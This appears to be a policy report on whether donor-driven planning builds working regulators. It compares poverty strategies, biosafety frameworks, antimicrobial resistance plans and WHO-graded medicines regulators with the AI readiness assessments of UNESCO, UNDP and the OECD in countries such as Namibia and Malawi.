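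The cases also complicate Dollar and Svensson's finding that adjustment loans succeeded more often under elected governments. Vietnam is a one-party state, and Nicaragua's election brought in a government that dropped its predecessor's plan. A new government may be more likely to carry out a reform it chose than one it inherited.

### The Paris Declaration

In March 2005 more than 100 donors and developing countries endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which adopted ownership as a principle for aid in general. Three of its five principles repeated ideas from the PRSP scheme: ownership, managing for results and harmonisation (coordination among donors). The other two were alignment, which meant that donors would support countries' own strategies and send money through their financial systems, and mutual accountability, which made donors and recipients answerable to each other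 for their promises.

The signatories also set 13 targets for 2010, and the OECD checked them in a survey of 78 countries that covered about three quarters of the core aid to developing countries. Donors and governments met one of the targets, according to *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (OECD, 2011). Six of the 13 are most relevant to building institutions.

| What the survey measured | Target for 2010 | Result |
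|---|---|---|
| Countries with a development strategy rated A or B | 75% | 37% |
| Technical assistance given through coordinated programmes | 50% | 57% |
| Aid to governments that appeared in their budgets | 85% | 41% |
| Aid to governments paid in the planned year and entered in their accounts | 71% | 43% |
| Project offices working in parallel to the government's own | 565 | 1,158 |
| Countries where donors and government reviewed each other's performance | 100% | 38% |

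The figures for payment on time and for parallel offices cover the 32 countries that took part in both the 2006 and 2011 surveys.

The one target donors met was for coordinated technical assistance. A commentator at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, described this as donors keeping a promise to "talk more to each other". They had already passed the target by 2007, but the OECD found that support for building capacity often still followed what donors had to offer instead of what countries needed. The parallel offices matter more for a regulator because their jobs usually end with the project.

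The Declaration's monitors measured ownership by the World Bank's rating of each country's development strategy. As we would expect from the previous section, this measure was flawed because it was closer to a form target than a test of whether leaders wanted the strategy. The proportion of countries with a good rating had more than tripled since 2005, but even by this generous measure it reached only half the target.

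*The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (2011), by an independent team led by Bernard Wood, drew on evaluations in 22 countries and studies of 18 donors. It concluded that ownership had advanced furthest of the five principles, while managing for results and mutual accountability had advanced least. This is compatible with the missed target, because the team judged how far countries had moved, and many had started from a low point. The evaluation also found that, with some striking exceptions, donors had shown less commitment to changing their own systems than developing countries had, although the donors' part was easier. The clearest benefits were in health, where better-coordinated aid had plausibly improved results. Most countries had made little progress in putting the poorest people first.

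Wood and his colleagues repeatedly attributed success to support from senior politicians. But participation in their study was voluntary, so governments and donors that cared about the Declaration were probably overrepresented. The World Bank and the European Commission did not take part directly.

### Who is "the country"?

Buiter, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, argued in *Country Ownership* (2004) that the term had become so misleading that it should be "put out of its misery". He identified four things people mean when they say a country owns a programme: it designed the programme, agrees with the objectives, believes the programme will achieve them, or carries it out. The first and last meanings also have weaker versions. In the weakest version of the first, a government counts as owning a programme if the World Bank and the IMF wrote it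 and told officials about it afterwards.

By that standard, ownership means only that officials agree with donors. A minister who needs a loan has a strong reason to agree, so a donor cannot tell from agreement alone whether anyone will act once the money arrives.

Buiter also objected to treating a country as if it were one person with one will. He asked what ownership would mean in Uzbekistan, whose president, Islam Karimov, ruled without real opposition, and whether Karimov's agreement would be enough. Buiter thought a "country-owned" programme often had the support only of "the people who own the country". Wider consultation did not solve this, because nobody could say how to combine the views of so many groups, and private businesses were badly underrepresented. Albania's evaluators also saw this problem with businesses. Business people came to discuss urgent problems in their own firms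 and stopped attending when officials did not address those problems.

Cambodia's narrow group of owners left out the officials who had to carry out the plan, and implementation suffered. Vietnam's plan belonged to a party elite that voters could not remove, and that elite had the power to carry it out. Narrow ownership may therefore be enough for implementation if it includes the people whose cooperation the plan needs, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is fair. The same applies to AI oversight, since a government could firmly own a regulator that never examines the police.

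Explanations based on ownership can also be circular. If people decide that a government owned its reform because the reform succeeded, ownership cannot explain the success. Buiter made a related point about the saying that programmes fail unless countries own them. He took it to mean that a programme fails if the people who must act are unwilling or unable to do so, which is true "but not very enlightening". He preferred to ask whether those people have an incentive to act.

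### Booth's answer

David Booth, a researcher at ODI, accepted much of this criticism but wanted to keep the idea of ownership. In *Aid effectiveness* (2011), he defined it by whether political incentives make a country's leaders care about long-run national goals. A good plan or a working budget process cannot substitute for that. He had already argued in *Aid effectiveness after Accra* (2008) that political change in the countries receiving aid mattered more "than anyone is admitting".

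Booth thought the Paris Declaration had answered the wrong question. It asked how donors could avoid weakening ownership that already existed, and so assumed that most poor countries had leaders committed to development. He considered this unrealistic, at least in low-income Africa, where many politicians stay in power by rewarding supporters in the short term. Donors who follow the official strategy in such a country may be matching their aid to a document that donors themselves prompted, while ministers pursue other policies.

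Tanzania is a success judged by its planning cycle, but a doubtful case on Booth's definition. He cited colleagues' research on the country's ruling party, which seemed to have several of the conditions for long-term economic leadership but did not manage to provide it.

Booth thought that outsiders could sometimes raise the chance of reform, whereas Dollar and Svensson told donors to take it largely as given. He started from a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from a change but nobody can safely move first. Suppose two parties win votes by handing out public jobs. Each might prefer a competent civil service, but a party that stops while the other continues will lose the next election. An outsider whom both sides trust can help them agree, or show one politician that better services also win votes.

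His examples were mostly small. In Nigeria, a British-funded project renegotiated supply arrangements so that many more farmers could afford Indian tractors. Another worked with state politicians to find out when delivering public services would benefit them politically. He admitted that such cases do not show how to develop national leadership, and that few people had documented successes at that level. He also thought that large volumes of aid tend to weaken the incentives he wanted to strengthen, because leaders who depend less on taxes have less need to satisfy taxpayers. The advice to find reformers is therefore better supported than the hope of helping to create them, though the evidence for it comes from loans and not from the patient brokering he proposed.

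### Signs that appear before a plan starts

To avoid circular reasoning, donors need signs of ownership that they can check before they know the outcome. The signs below come mostly from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are hypotheses for donors to test. Guinea's experience shows that consultations and a well-written strategy are weak evidence of ownership, because a government would produce them whether it wanted the reform or only the money.

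A better sign of country ownership is that officials started work on the problem before any donor offered to pay. Uganda's 1997 plan is the model, and Cambodia's earlier plan shows why donors should also ask who supported the first effort. For AI, such early work might be a data protection authority investigating an automated system or a ministry withdrawing a faulty one.

Involvement by the finance ministry is another factor. Uganda included its poverty programmes in the budget. Cambodia's finance ministry joined late, and a plan without support there depends on the next grant. A donor helping to set up a regulator could ask to see salaries for the first inspectors in the draft budget before signing the agreement.

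It also helps to know what the government has changed or refused. Albania's officials, for example, renamed their strategy and rewrote its purpose. A government that accepts every recommendation from its advisers may agree with them all or may not plan to act on any. Disagreements during drafting are easier to interpret, because officials seldom argue over a document they intend to ignore.

Nicaragua's experience suggests looking beyond the current leader. A donor can check when the next election is due and whether the plan has supporters in parliament, in the opposition, among senior civil servants who will stay, and among the officials who must change their habits. In Cambodia, senior staff in the ministries that had to deliver the plan had taken little part in it.

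A country with few of these signs may still be worth helping, because successful reform may bring the largest benefits in difficult places. Dollar and Svensson asked donors to multiply the benefit by a realistic chance of success, and to stop assuming that more conditions or more staff would raise that chance.

Booth cared most about whether a particular politician gains from the reform, which is also the hardest sign to observe. People who do the kind of work he recommended say they must be able to answer the politician's question "what's in it for me?" For an AI regulator, the answer depends on the minister. A minister who faces public anger over wrongly stopped benefits may want an inspector who can find the fault, while one who has promised foreign investors few rules may want the office to open and then do very little.

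## What happened when donors helped countries regulate other technologies?

Besides asking governments for poverty strategies, donors have helped them regulate technologies such as genetically modified organisms, antibiotics and medicines. The records of that work are worth comparing.

In each field, governments got money, training or advice from abroad, but the outsiders asked for different things. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped countries write a framework for regulating genetically modified organisms. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners asked for a national plan against drug-resistant infections. For medicines, WHO examines the national regulator and grades how well it does its job.

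### Biosafety frameworks for more than 100 countries

In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on moving living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, between countries. A government that receives a request to import modified maize for planting has to assess the risks and decide whether to allow it. This requires a law, an office to handle applications, scientists who can judge them, and a way to check what farmers plant, and many of the poorer signatories had little of this.

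The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects in developing countries, agreed to help, and UNEP ran the project. From June 2001 the project offered countries workshops, written guides and money for drafting a national biosafety framework. Each framework was meant to cover policy, legal rules and procedures, trained staff, an information system and public awareness.

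In *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, Watts (2017) reviewed the project's final evaluation for GEF's own evaluation office. The project cost about $39 million, of which GEF paid $26 million and UNEP and the participating governments paid nearly all the rest. UNEP had expected to finish in three and a half years but took six. When the project closed in June 2007, 98 countries had completed a framework. Two smaller GEF grants had brought in more countries, and the eventual total was 123.

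UNEP had allowed each country 18 months to prepare a national biosafety framework (NBF). In 2005 GEF's evaluators thought 28 to 30 months would be more realistic, since officials also had to train staff, consult the public and cooperate with neighbouring countries. They also noticed that by 2005 UNEP was aiming only for completed drafts and no longer for working systems. In the terms Buch and colleagues used for World Bank projects, a function target had become a form target. The project document had made this easy, because it described the outcome as "100 NBF prepared" and did not say how complete or how good a framework had to be.

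### What became of the frameworks

Judged by the number of documents produced, UNEP did what it had promised, and in its last progress review it rated the outcome highly satisfactory. Watts also considered what countries had done with the documents and rated the outcome two grades lower, as moderately satisfactory.

In their 2016 final evaluation, Camillo Risoli and Julia Niggebrugge sorted the countries into three rough groups. About 25–30 percent had moved steadily towards implementation and were making better decisions. Another 40–50 percent had made some progress, such as passing a law or naming an authority, but their systems did not fully work, often because they lacked regulations and procedures. The remaining 25–30 percent had taken no significant steps. If these shares hold for all 123 countries, 31 to 37 had systems that were clearly moving forward nine years after the project closed.

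Many governments had a usable text and did little with it, as Guinea did with a poverty strategy that was a "good document". The two evaluators rated 23 of the 37 frameworks they sampled moderately satisfactory or better, so bad drafting does not explain the lack of action.

Lack of money was one obstacle. The evaluators asked the same 37 countries whether they had a way to fund the framework from their own budgets. Eleven said yes, 8 said to some extent, 13 said no and 5 did not answer. A domestic budget line is one of the four tests for a working oversight body, so at most about half of the countries could have passed that test. Even the more advanced countries said they were short of money for staff and laboratory equipment.

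UNEP spent between $100,000 and $200,000 on drafting in each sampled country, with an average of $137,000, and the evaluators found no correlation between the amount and the quality of the framework. But the largest sums were only about twice the smallest, which makes any effect hard to detect in 37 countries. The result also concerns the quality of the document, so we can infer little from it about what paying inspectors for several years would have achieved.

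The GEF Evaluation Office reported in *Signposts* (2006) that the biosafety project worked well in countries that already had some experience and competence in biosafety, and less well in the others. The office, now called the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, had visited 11 countries and surveyed others, according to its later summary. Risoli and Niggebrugge blamed the "one size fits all" approach, under which UNEP spread its time, money and advice fairly evenly, although countries started from very different positions.

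Training was also limited. UNEP held 13 workshops of about four days each for groups of neighbouring countries, and 994 people from 128 countries attended. Four days is long enough to explain what the treaty requires, but not to train someone to judge whether a modified plant will spread its genes to wild relatives. GEF's evaluators recommended longer training for specialists and help tailored to each country. They also found that few countries had linked biosafety to their existing systems for managing other risks.

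The project did have one clear success. The same evaluators concluded that GEF's support had helped countries ratify the treaty sooner. But ratification is also a formal step, and it costs less than running the regulator that the treaty calls for.

### Fifteen countries that went further

GEF paid separately for 15 countries to put their frameworks into practice, and UNEP asked them to turn their drafts into working rules and institutions. Eight of them (Bulgaria, Cameroon, China, Cuba, Kenya, Namibia, Poland and Uganda) started three-year projects in 2002. The other seven (Cambodia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Lithuania, Moldova, Slovakia and Vietnam) started four-year projects in 2006.

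The results were better in the 15 countries covered by Reddy and Risoli (2012) in *Terminal Evaluation of Selected UNEP-GEF Biosafety Implementation Projects*. They sent questionnaires to all 15 and visited eight. Nearly all had a national biosafety law, and the authorities could handle applications and assess risks, though some did so much better than others. Governments contributed more of their own money than they had planned. Reddy and Risoli thought the benefits were moderately likely to last, whereas Risoli and Niggebrugge later judged this moderately unlikely for the global project.

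They also found that a country's existing institutions had played "a crucial role". Where those worked well, biosafety fitted into them. Elsewhere, ministries did not take over the activity the project had created, and parliaments took longer to pass laws than the planners had assumed.

The more demanding goal does not explain the whole improvement. Six of the 15 countries (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia) joined the European Union in 2004 or 2007, and members have to apply its rules on genetically modified organisms, so their governments would have needed a regulator even without UNEP. The EU's requirements may also explain why GEF's evaluators found neighbouring countries harmonising their rules only where those countries were preparing to join.

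Some frameworks also had a problem that better drafting could not solve. Reddy and Risoli pointed out that some countries do not attract companies that develop modified crops, because their markets or farming systems do not suit them. The authority there may have a law, an office and a procedure but receive very few applications, so it cannot build up a record of decisions, and a finance minister could reasonably question its staffing.

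Analysts in Ghanaian ministers' offices began using ChatGPT and Claude without anyone first applying to a regulator. An AI oversight body that can only approve what companies submit may therefore be as idle as a biosafety office without applicants, but one that can go into ministries and inspect what officials already use will have work from the first day.

### Plans against drug-resistant infections

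Antimicrobial resistance means that bacteria and other microbes survive the medicines meant to kill them. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021. To slow the spread of resistance, governments have to control antibiotic sales, keep hospitals clean and fund laboratories that test which drugs still work. Much of this is regulation, and it depends on thousands of pharmacists, doctors and farmers changing what they do.

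In 2015 WHO's member states adopted a global action plan on antimicrobial resistance and committed themselves to writing national ones. WHO and three other international bodies now survey every country's progress each year. The number of countries reporting that they had developed a plan rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 in 2026, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). But only 22 percent of countries reported both the necessary funding and full implementation, and only 36 percent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi.

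The 2024 survey, which 186 countries answered, gives more detail. *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), by WHO, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), UNEP and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), breaks down the answers by income.

| Income group (countries replying) | Had a plan | Had costed, budgeted and monitored it | Had money for it in the national budget |
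|---|---|---|---|
| High (62) | 87% | 34% | 26% |
| Upper-middle (51) | 92% | 12% | 4% |
| Lower-middle (47) | 94% | 34% | 0% |
| Low (26) | 96% | 42% | 0% |
| All (186) | 91% | 29% | 10% |

The poorest countries were the most likely to have a plan for antimicrobial resistance (AMR) and to have estimated its cost. Yet none of the 73 low- and lower-middle-income countries had set aside money for it in the national budget. A costed plan is useful for approaching donors, and WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Tracking implementation progress of AMR national action plans* (2025) gives fundraising as the reason for costing one. This fits the argument that governments dependent on aid focus on what donors reward. But richer governments may also have less need to cost a separate plan if hospitals and laboratories already do most of the work.

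The African office's report covers the 47 countries in its region, which excludes some North African countries, such as Egypt. The survey has a scale from A to E, and a country must meet the requirements of each level before it can claim the next.

| What the country had | Countries, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| A plan (level B or higher) | 45 |
| A plan that the government had approved and was carrying out (C or higher) | 35 |
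| A costed and budgeted plan, with monitoring (D or higher) | 22 |
| Money for it in the national budget (E) | 0 |

The zero probably overstates the lack of domestic money. In 43 of these countries the plan is linked to others, such as the general health plan, so a health ministry may be paying for clean water in hospitals without a budget line that mentions resistance. Two-thirds of all countries said they were implementing their plans, so the international organisations assumed that other resources were supporting the work. Some of that money comes from abroad. According to *A year of multisectoral AMR action*, by the four organisations' Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, a donor trust fund gave many countries their first dedicated money for carrying out their plans.

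Andrews found a gap between rules and practice in African budgets, and the same gap appears in antimicrobial regulation. In 2024, 20 of the 26 low-income countries had laws on the prescription and sale of antimicrobials for people, but only 5 monitored total sales. In May 2026, WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* reported that many countries in the agency's Eastern Mediterranean region regulate sales but, with few exceptions, enforce the rules poorly.

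All these figures come from officials who were assessing their own governments and had some reason to be generous. WHO also changed the questionnaire in 2025, so the rise from 10 percent with national funding to 22 percent with funding and full implementation does not measure progress. A government could report that it has the necessary funding even if much of it comes from a donor.

### What happened when a donor paid for laboratories

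In 2016 the British government tried a narrower approach by setting up the Fleming Fund, which committed up to £475 million over ten years to help low- and middle-income countries detect drug-resistant infections and use the results. The fund concentrated on whether laboratories and ministries could produce data, rather than asking for another plan.

Drake et al. (2026) compared 22 countries that the fund supported with other countries eligible for aid. Using the same annual survey, they calculated how much each country's answers changed between 2019 and 2024, then compared the average change in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between the countries, such as geography. It cannot remove the effect of something that changed in the supported countries for other reasons.

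National surveillance of resistance in people improved more in the supported countries. Their average change was 0.11 higher on a scale from −1 (the largest possible decline) to 1 (the largest possible gain), which equals a little under half a level on the five-level survey question. The supported countries were also about 25 percent more likely to report using surveillance data for decisions about animal health.

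This is a modest gain from a large programme, and the evidence for it is not strong. If the fund had made no difference, the probability of seeing a gain at least this large by chance would have been 4.6 percent, just under the usual limit of 5 percent. But the researchers looked at 15 topics. If the fund had made no difference to any of them, and the topics were independent of one another, the chance of at least one result under that limit would still have been about 54 percent. In addition, officials who had received British money filled in the survey, and they may have wanted to show that it had worked.

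Even so, the study has a comparison group, which the evaluations of biosafety frameworks lacked. Across all countries, the researchers saw clear progress on only 4 of their 15 topics, and two of those concerned the surveillance systems themselves. They also cited other scholars' sharper criticism that poorer countries' national plans are often mimicry and richer countries' plans are posturing. The ten-year fund ended in March 2026, so the next few surveys should show whether the laboratories keep reporting without it.

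### Grades for medicines regulators

A medicines regulator decides which drugs companies may sell, inspects factories and pharmacies, tests samples and tracks side effects. WHO assesses national regulators against more than 260 indicators and gives each a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the regulator does part of its essential work. A level 3 system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving.

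A regulator usually starts by assessing itself, much as governments do for antimicrobial resistance, but WHO then sends its own assessors to look for evidence that staff are carrying out the procedures. The assessors give the regulator a list of gaps, and it can ask for another assessment when it has closed them. The indicators include laws and organisation charts, but a regulator with nothing else would stay near the bottom of the scale.

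In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country at WHO maturity level 3, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Tanzania was the first, in 2018, and the others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Zimbabwe.

Ghana has twice promised a Responsible AI Office but has not set one up, yet it runs a medicines regulator that WHO considers stable and well-functioning. A general lack of administrative capacity therefore cannot fully explain the missing office. However, the medicines regulator has had much longer to develop, as Ghana has had a food and drugs agency since the 1990s.

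Mozambique is a similar case, because its government had some of Africa's best financial laws and systems but officials used them much less well. A week before WHO announced the grade, the country's medicines regulator seized unlabelled medicine and unidentified liquids from a private clinic in Maputo that had reportedly been giving them to patients. Police and anti-corruption officials took part, according to allAfrica's *Anarme Seizes Unspecified Quantity of Unlabeled Medicine* (2026). A seizure is the kind of decision required by the fourth test for a working oversight body. This one also suggested that the regulator still misses a lot, since only the regulator can authorise medicine imports and officials did not know how these products had entered the country.

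### What a regulator gains from the grade

Some countries have a financial reason to seek a higher grade. WHO will not consider a vaccine for prequalification, the approval that UN agencies look for when they buy in bulk, unless the regulator in the producing country is at level 3 or above. A company that wants to make vaccines in Africa and sell them to UNICEF therefore needs a regulator of at least level 3 in the country where it makes them.

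Manufacturers also press for better regulation in other ways. In The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026), Delese Mimi Darko, who leads the African Union's African Medicines Agency, described a vaccine manufacturer asking whether the agency could help companies reach several African markets without a completely separate process in each country. Companies can get approval faster if national regulators trust one another's work, and WHO's grade gives regulators a reason to do so.

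Ethiopia, the ninth African country to reach level 3, now produces more than 40 percent of its medicine supply at home. The World Bank's *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future* (2026) credits regulation, an industrial zone at Kilinto and two research centres with bringing jobs and exports. The Bank helps fund such projects and has an interest in presenting them well, and its account does not separate the effect of the regulator from that of the industrial zone. But the account shows why an industry ministry might support a regulator's budget.

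Governments also like to announce their grades. In July 2026 Benin's government published a report, *Réglementation pharmaceutique*, whose title describes the country as close to reaching level 3. Politicians would have less reason to boast about the assessment if every country passed it.

How much these regulators still depend on outside money is less clear. A regulator could reach level 3 while donors pay for some of its staff or equipment, so the grade is better evidence of a record of decisions than of domestic funding. Unlike most public bodies, medicines regulators can charge companies for applications and inspections. This income makes them less dependent on donors and the treasury, but more dependent on the companies they oversee.

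Some dependence on foreign facilities remains after a country's regulator qualifies. To sell a generic medicine, a company has to show that the medicine is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the active ingredient into the blood in the same way as the original. Xinhua's *Harmonized regulatory frameworks urged in Africa to advance pharmaceutical self-reliance* (2026) reports that experts at a workshop in Addis Ababa in October 2026 said companies in Eastern and Southern Africa rely heavily on foreign centres for these tests, which raises their costs and delays approvals. Ethiopia's government organised the workshop with a regional organisation and the World Bank. So more than a year after its regulator qualified, Ethiopia was still working with a donor to fill gaps in the wider system.

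### Aviation, where failing has a price

The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation authorities supervise their airlines to international standards. If an authority falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after American experts advised the Mexican authority on fixing the problems. Airlines that lose new routes to competitors have a reason to press their government to hire more inspectors. But Mexico is richer than most countries that depend on aid, and few poor countries have airlines that fly to the United States, so the case is better evidence about incentives than about what a weak administration can do.

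### How far the comparison holds

The figures do not directly show that countries do better when outsiders test what a regulator does than when outsiders ask for a plan.

| | Biosafety frameworks | Antimicrobial resistance plans | Medicines regulators in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders looked for | A written framework | A written plan | Evidence that the regulator does its job |
| Who judged what followed | Evaluators, years later | Governments themselves | WHO's assessors |
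| Countries with the document | 123 | 173 | Not counted |
| Countries with a system that works or is moving towards it | 25–30% | 22% | 10 of 54 (19%) |

We cannot use the table to rank the three approaches, because the percentages measure different things. The medicines regulators seem to have done worst on these numbers, but "moved steadily towards implementation" is much easier to satisfy than WHO's level 3, and the 22 percent comes from governments grading themselves. The table does show that a hard test did not bring most African countries up to standard.

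The test did change what donors and citizens can know. Ten African regulators are at level 3, and people can be fairly sure that those ten do most of their job. Someone who counted antimicrobial resistance plans in 2026 would conclude that nearly every country was dealing with the problem, unless they also asked about funding. UNEP did not learn which biosafety systems worked until evaluators checked, long after it had spent the money.

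The ten may also have succeeded for other reasons. For example, governments choose when to put a regulator forward for formal assessment, and they are more likely to do so if it is already strong. UNEP, by contrast, took on almost any eligible country that asked. To find out what grading itself contributes, researchers would have to compare similar regulators that did and did not seek a grade, or follow the same regulators before and after grading.

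Demand at home also differed between medicines and biosafety. Every country uses medicines, people get ill or die when those medicines are fake, and drug companies want a regulator that foreign buyers trust. In most countries, few people were asking for a biosafety authority, and some countries had no genetically modified crops to regulate. If WHO had graded biosafety authorities as strictly as medicines regulators, many governments might have declined to take part. Outsiders can design a better test, but they cannot easily create demand for a good regulator among companies and patients.

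A test can also put off the governments that most need help. In the earlier example, a weak government with an even chance of success did best to turn down a demanding target. WHO's scale partly avoids this, because a regulator that moves from level 1 to level 2 gets credit for it and a list of what to do next. A single pass mark would have given the weaker African regulators little reason to start.

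AI companies will not create much of this demand. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude can sell in Ghana without a well-graded AI regulator there, whereas a vaccine maker needs a well-graded medicines regulator before it can sell to the UN. Pressure would have to come from others, such as hospitals that want to know whether a diagnostic tool works on their patients, people who have lost a benefit because of a faulty system, or local software firms that hope to sell to governments abroad. A readiness assessment like UNESCO's in Ghana will not create that pressure by itself, because it is more like the survey question about having a plan than a visit from WHO's assessors.

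## Who helps governments write AI strategies, and are the incentives the same?

Governments that wrote PRSPs all dealt with the same two lenders under the same rules. A ministry writing an AI strategy can get help from several sources, sometimes at once. UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) survey the country and sometimes help draft the strategy. The OECD offers a questionnaire that officials fill in themselves. Foreign aid agencies pay for advisers and workshops, and technology companies contribute money and staff.

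### UNESCO's readiness assessment

In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and asked for a way to measure how ready each of them was to apply it. UNESCO launched a long questionnaire for this purpose in December 2022. *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (UNESCO, 2023) contains the questions and a guide to using them.

UNESCO groups the questions under five headings: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. They range from whether the country has a data protection law to how many people have electricity and how far away the nearest data centre is.

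UNESCO staff first seek support from senior politicians. An independent consultant or research organisation then carries out the assessment with a national team of officials, academics, business people and civil society groups. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and the members agree a work plan. A second workshop can deal with missing data, and the team presents a draft to a wider audience at a final workshop. UNESCO then publishes a country report with a roadmap that suggests institutions to build or strengthen. The report is meant to help the government write or improve a national AI strategy, and to help UNESCO decide what training to offer.

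Two details of the method could make the reports resemble one another. First, if money is short, one consultant may cover several countries, which recalls the ministers' complaint in the 1990s that one country's paper was hard to tell from another's. Second, the opening question is whether the government plans to apply the Recommendation by setting up a national AI ethics commission "or through other measures". Officials can name other measures, but UNESCO has suggested an institution before anyone has described a problem.

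UNESCO, however, tells teams to look beyond whether a law exists, to add details beyond those requested, and to explain whether the obstacles are money, skills or politics. A good team could write a report that fits its country closely.

### What Namibia did with its assessment

Namibia's government was working on AI before UNESCO became involved. In 2022, a national task force on new technologies reported that the country had weak digital infrastructure, too few skilled workers and unclear policies, according to *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The task force recommended a national AI institute.

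The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology, a public body, then carried out UNESCO's assessment with the education ministry, and they launched the report in August 2025. Gaiseb reported in *Namibia assesses AI readiness* that a national strategy and an advisory council were supposed to follow.

Some of the findings were specific to Namibia. CIPIT's summary describes overlapping responsibilities among the information ministry, the education ministry, the research commission and the prime minister's office. A data protection bill from 2023 still had not become law. The team also noted that 1,311 of the country's 2,004 schools had an internet connection in 2023.

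The commission's chief executive and two of its staff gave their own account in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026). Namibia still had no AI strategy when they wrote, but a working group was preparing one. On 23 September 2026 the commission opened a National AI Institute organised around four gaps from the assessment, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026).

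Lameck Amugongo, an AI ethics adviser based in Europe, thought the assessment had added little. In *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, published in The Namibian, he pointed out that the institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and ethical rules had been on the country's agenda for three or four years. He would rather have spent the money on electricity and computer laboratories for rural schools.

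If he is right about the overlap, UNESCO's report may have been redundant, but it was probably not a foreign template, since Namibians had already made the same recommendations. The report may also have helped the institute open, which happened 13 months after the report's launch, when the institute had been a proposal for about three years. However, the government's development plan for 2025 to 2031 also called for an AI research centre, so UNESCO doesn't deserve all the credit.

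Peters and colleagues describe the institute's tasks as coordinating research, encouraging people to use AI, supporting innovation and recruiting experts. It is not an oversight body. The assessment had named a lack of regulation among the main obstacles, yet in 2026 the data protection law was still on the commission's list of next steps. Several ministries can probably agree more easily on an institute that promotes AI than on a regulator that could stop one of them from using it.

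### Three assessments in Malawi

In June 2025 Malawi's minister told a UNESCO forum in Bangkok that Malawi was among 28 African countries that had completed the assessment, according to allAfrica's *Kabwila*. *Malawi secures full membership in African Telecommunications Union*, Maravi Express' report on the same speech, described the assessment as "nearly completed". Malawi's National Commission for Science and Technology (NCST, 2026) reported that participants at a workshop in Lilongwe were still discussing preliminary findings on 22 July 2026. A total that included countries at Malawi's stage in June 2025 would therefore overstate how many had finished.

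UNESCO was one of several outside organisations assessing Malawi. In January 2026 UNDP published its *Digital Readiness Assessment (DRA) Malawi Report* (2026), a survey of connectivity, regulation, skills and digital public services. The information minister called it the foundation for a National Digital Strategy, according to UNDP's *Malawi Launches First-Ever Digital Readiness Assessment to Guide Inclusive Digital Transformation*. In May, the UN Technology Bank (2026), which helps the least developed countries obtain technology, launched a Technology Needs Assessment with the government. The workshop on UNESCO's report took place ten weeks later.

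The three assessments had different purposes, but each took up officials' time in a small administration, and two were supposed to lead to separate national strategies. Cambodia's officials had a similar problem when the lenders asked for a poverty strategy and the Asian Development Bank supported a development plan.

UNESCO's report is meant to guide Malawi's AI strategy, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem*. In the report, 27.7 percent of people are online and 4.2 percent of households own a computer. UNESCO recommended strong data protection, and Malawi already had a Data Protection Act from 2024. Malawi would next need to find money and staff to enforce the Act. The government can request both in its strategy, but the strategy won't provide them.

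### UNDP and the OECD

UNDP calls its own survey an AI Landscape Assessment. It completed 26 of them between 2024 and 2026 and was working on 10 more when it published *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) in July. It chose countries partly because their governments asked and partly to suit its own programmes. The report looks for patterns across the 26 assessments and deliberately does not rank them. Its main argument is that AI is already in use in many countries, so officials should stop treating readiness as preparation and find out which risks and dependencies have already appeared.

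UNDP also helps to write strategies. For its Europe and Central Asia region, it listed five kinds of support, including drafting a strategy and carrying out an assessment, which it described as an "entry point for deeper work". It worked on the strategy that Mauritius launched in April 2026, according to UNDP (2026). An organisation that both assesses countries and helps write their strategies has some reason to find that a country needs one. But its staff may also know the country better after an assessment, which would make them more useful advisers.

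UNDP promises in a description of its assessment not to impose a single model. Its offer to Europe and Central Asia differs slightly, since strategies there are to be in line with EU rules "where relevant". That is sensible for a country that hopes to join the EU, for the same reason that biosafety rules took hold in countries that were joining.

The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit for officials includes an online self-assessment. A worksheet for it (OECD, 2026) has 85 questions, 21 of them about governance and institutions. Officials answer each by ticking one of four boxes: no or don't know, planned, in progress, or implemented. The table compares the UNESCO and OECD questions that come closest to the four tests for a working oversight body.

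| Test | UNESCO asks | The OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Is there a data protection body, and what is its mandate? Can regulators or courts request information about how AI systems work? | Does a public body have a formal mandate to coordinate AI policy? |
| Domestic budget line | Does the strategy allocate money to the measures it recommends? | Does the strategy have a multi-year budget line or dedicated funding in the national budget? |
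| Own staff | Which ministries are responsible for AI governance, and who is on the teams? | Is there funded training in technical and regulatory skills for public servants? |
| Record of decisions | Has anyone assessed whether the data protection law works? | Is data protection law effectively implemented and enforced? |

Both sets of questions are better than asking only whether a plan exists. An honest answer to the OECD's budget question would reveal the gap that the antimicrobial surveys found in poor countries. But neither organisation asks how many inspectors a regulator employs or what it decided last year. A ministry with a data protection law and no enforcement could tick "in progress" for years, and no outsider would come to check, whereas WHO sends assessors to check medicines regulators.

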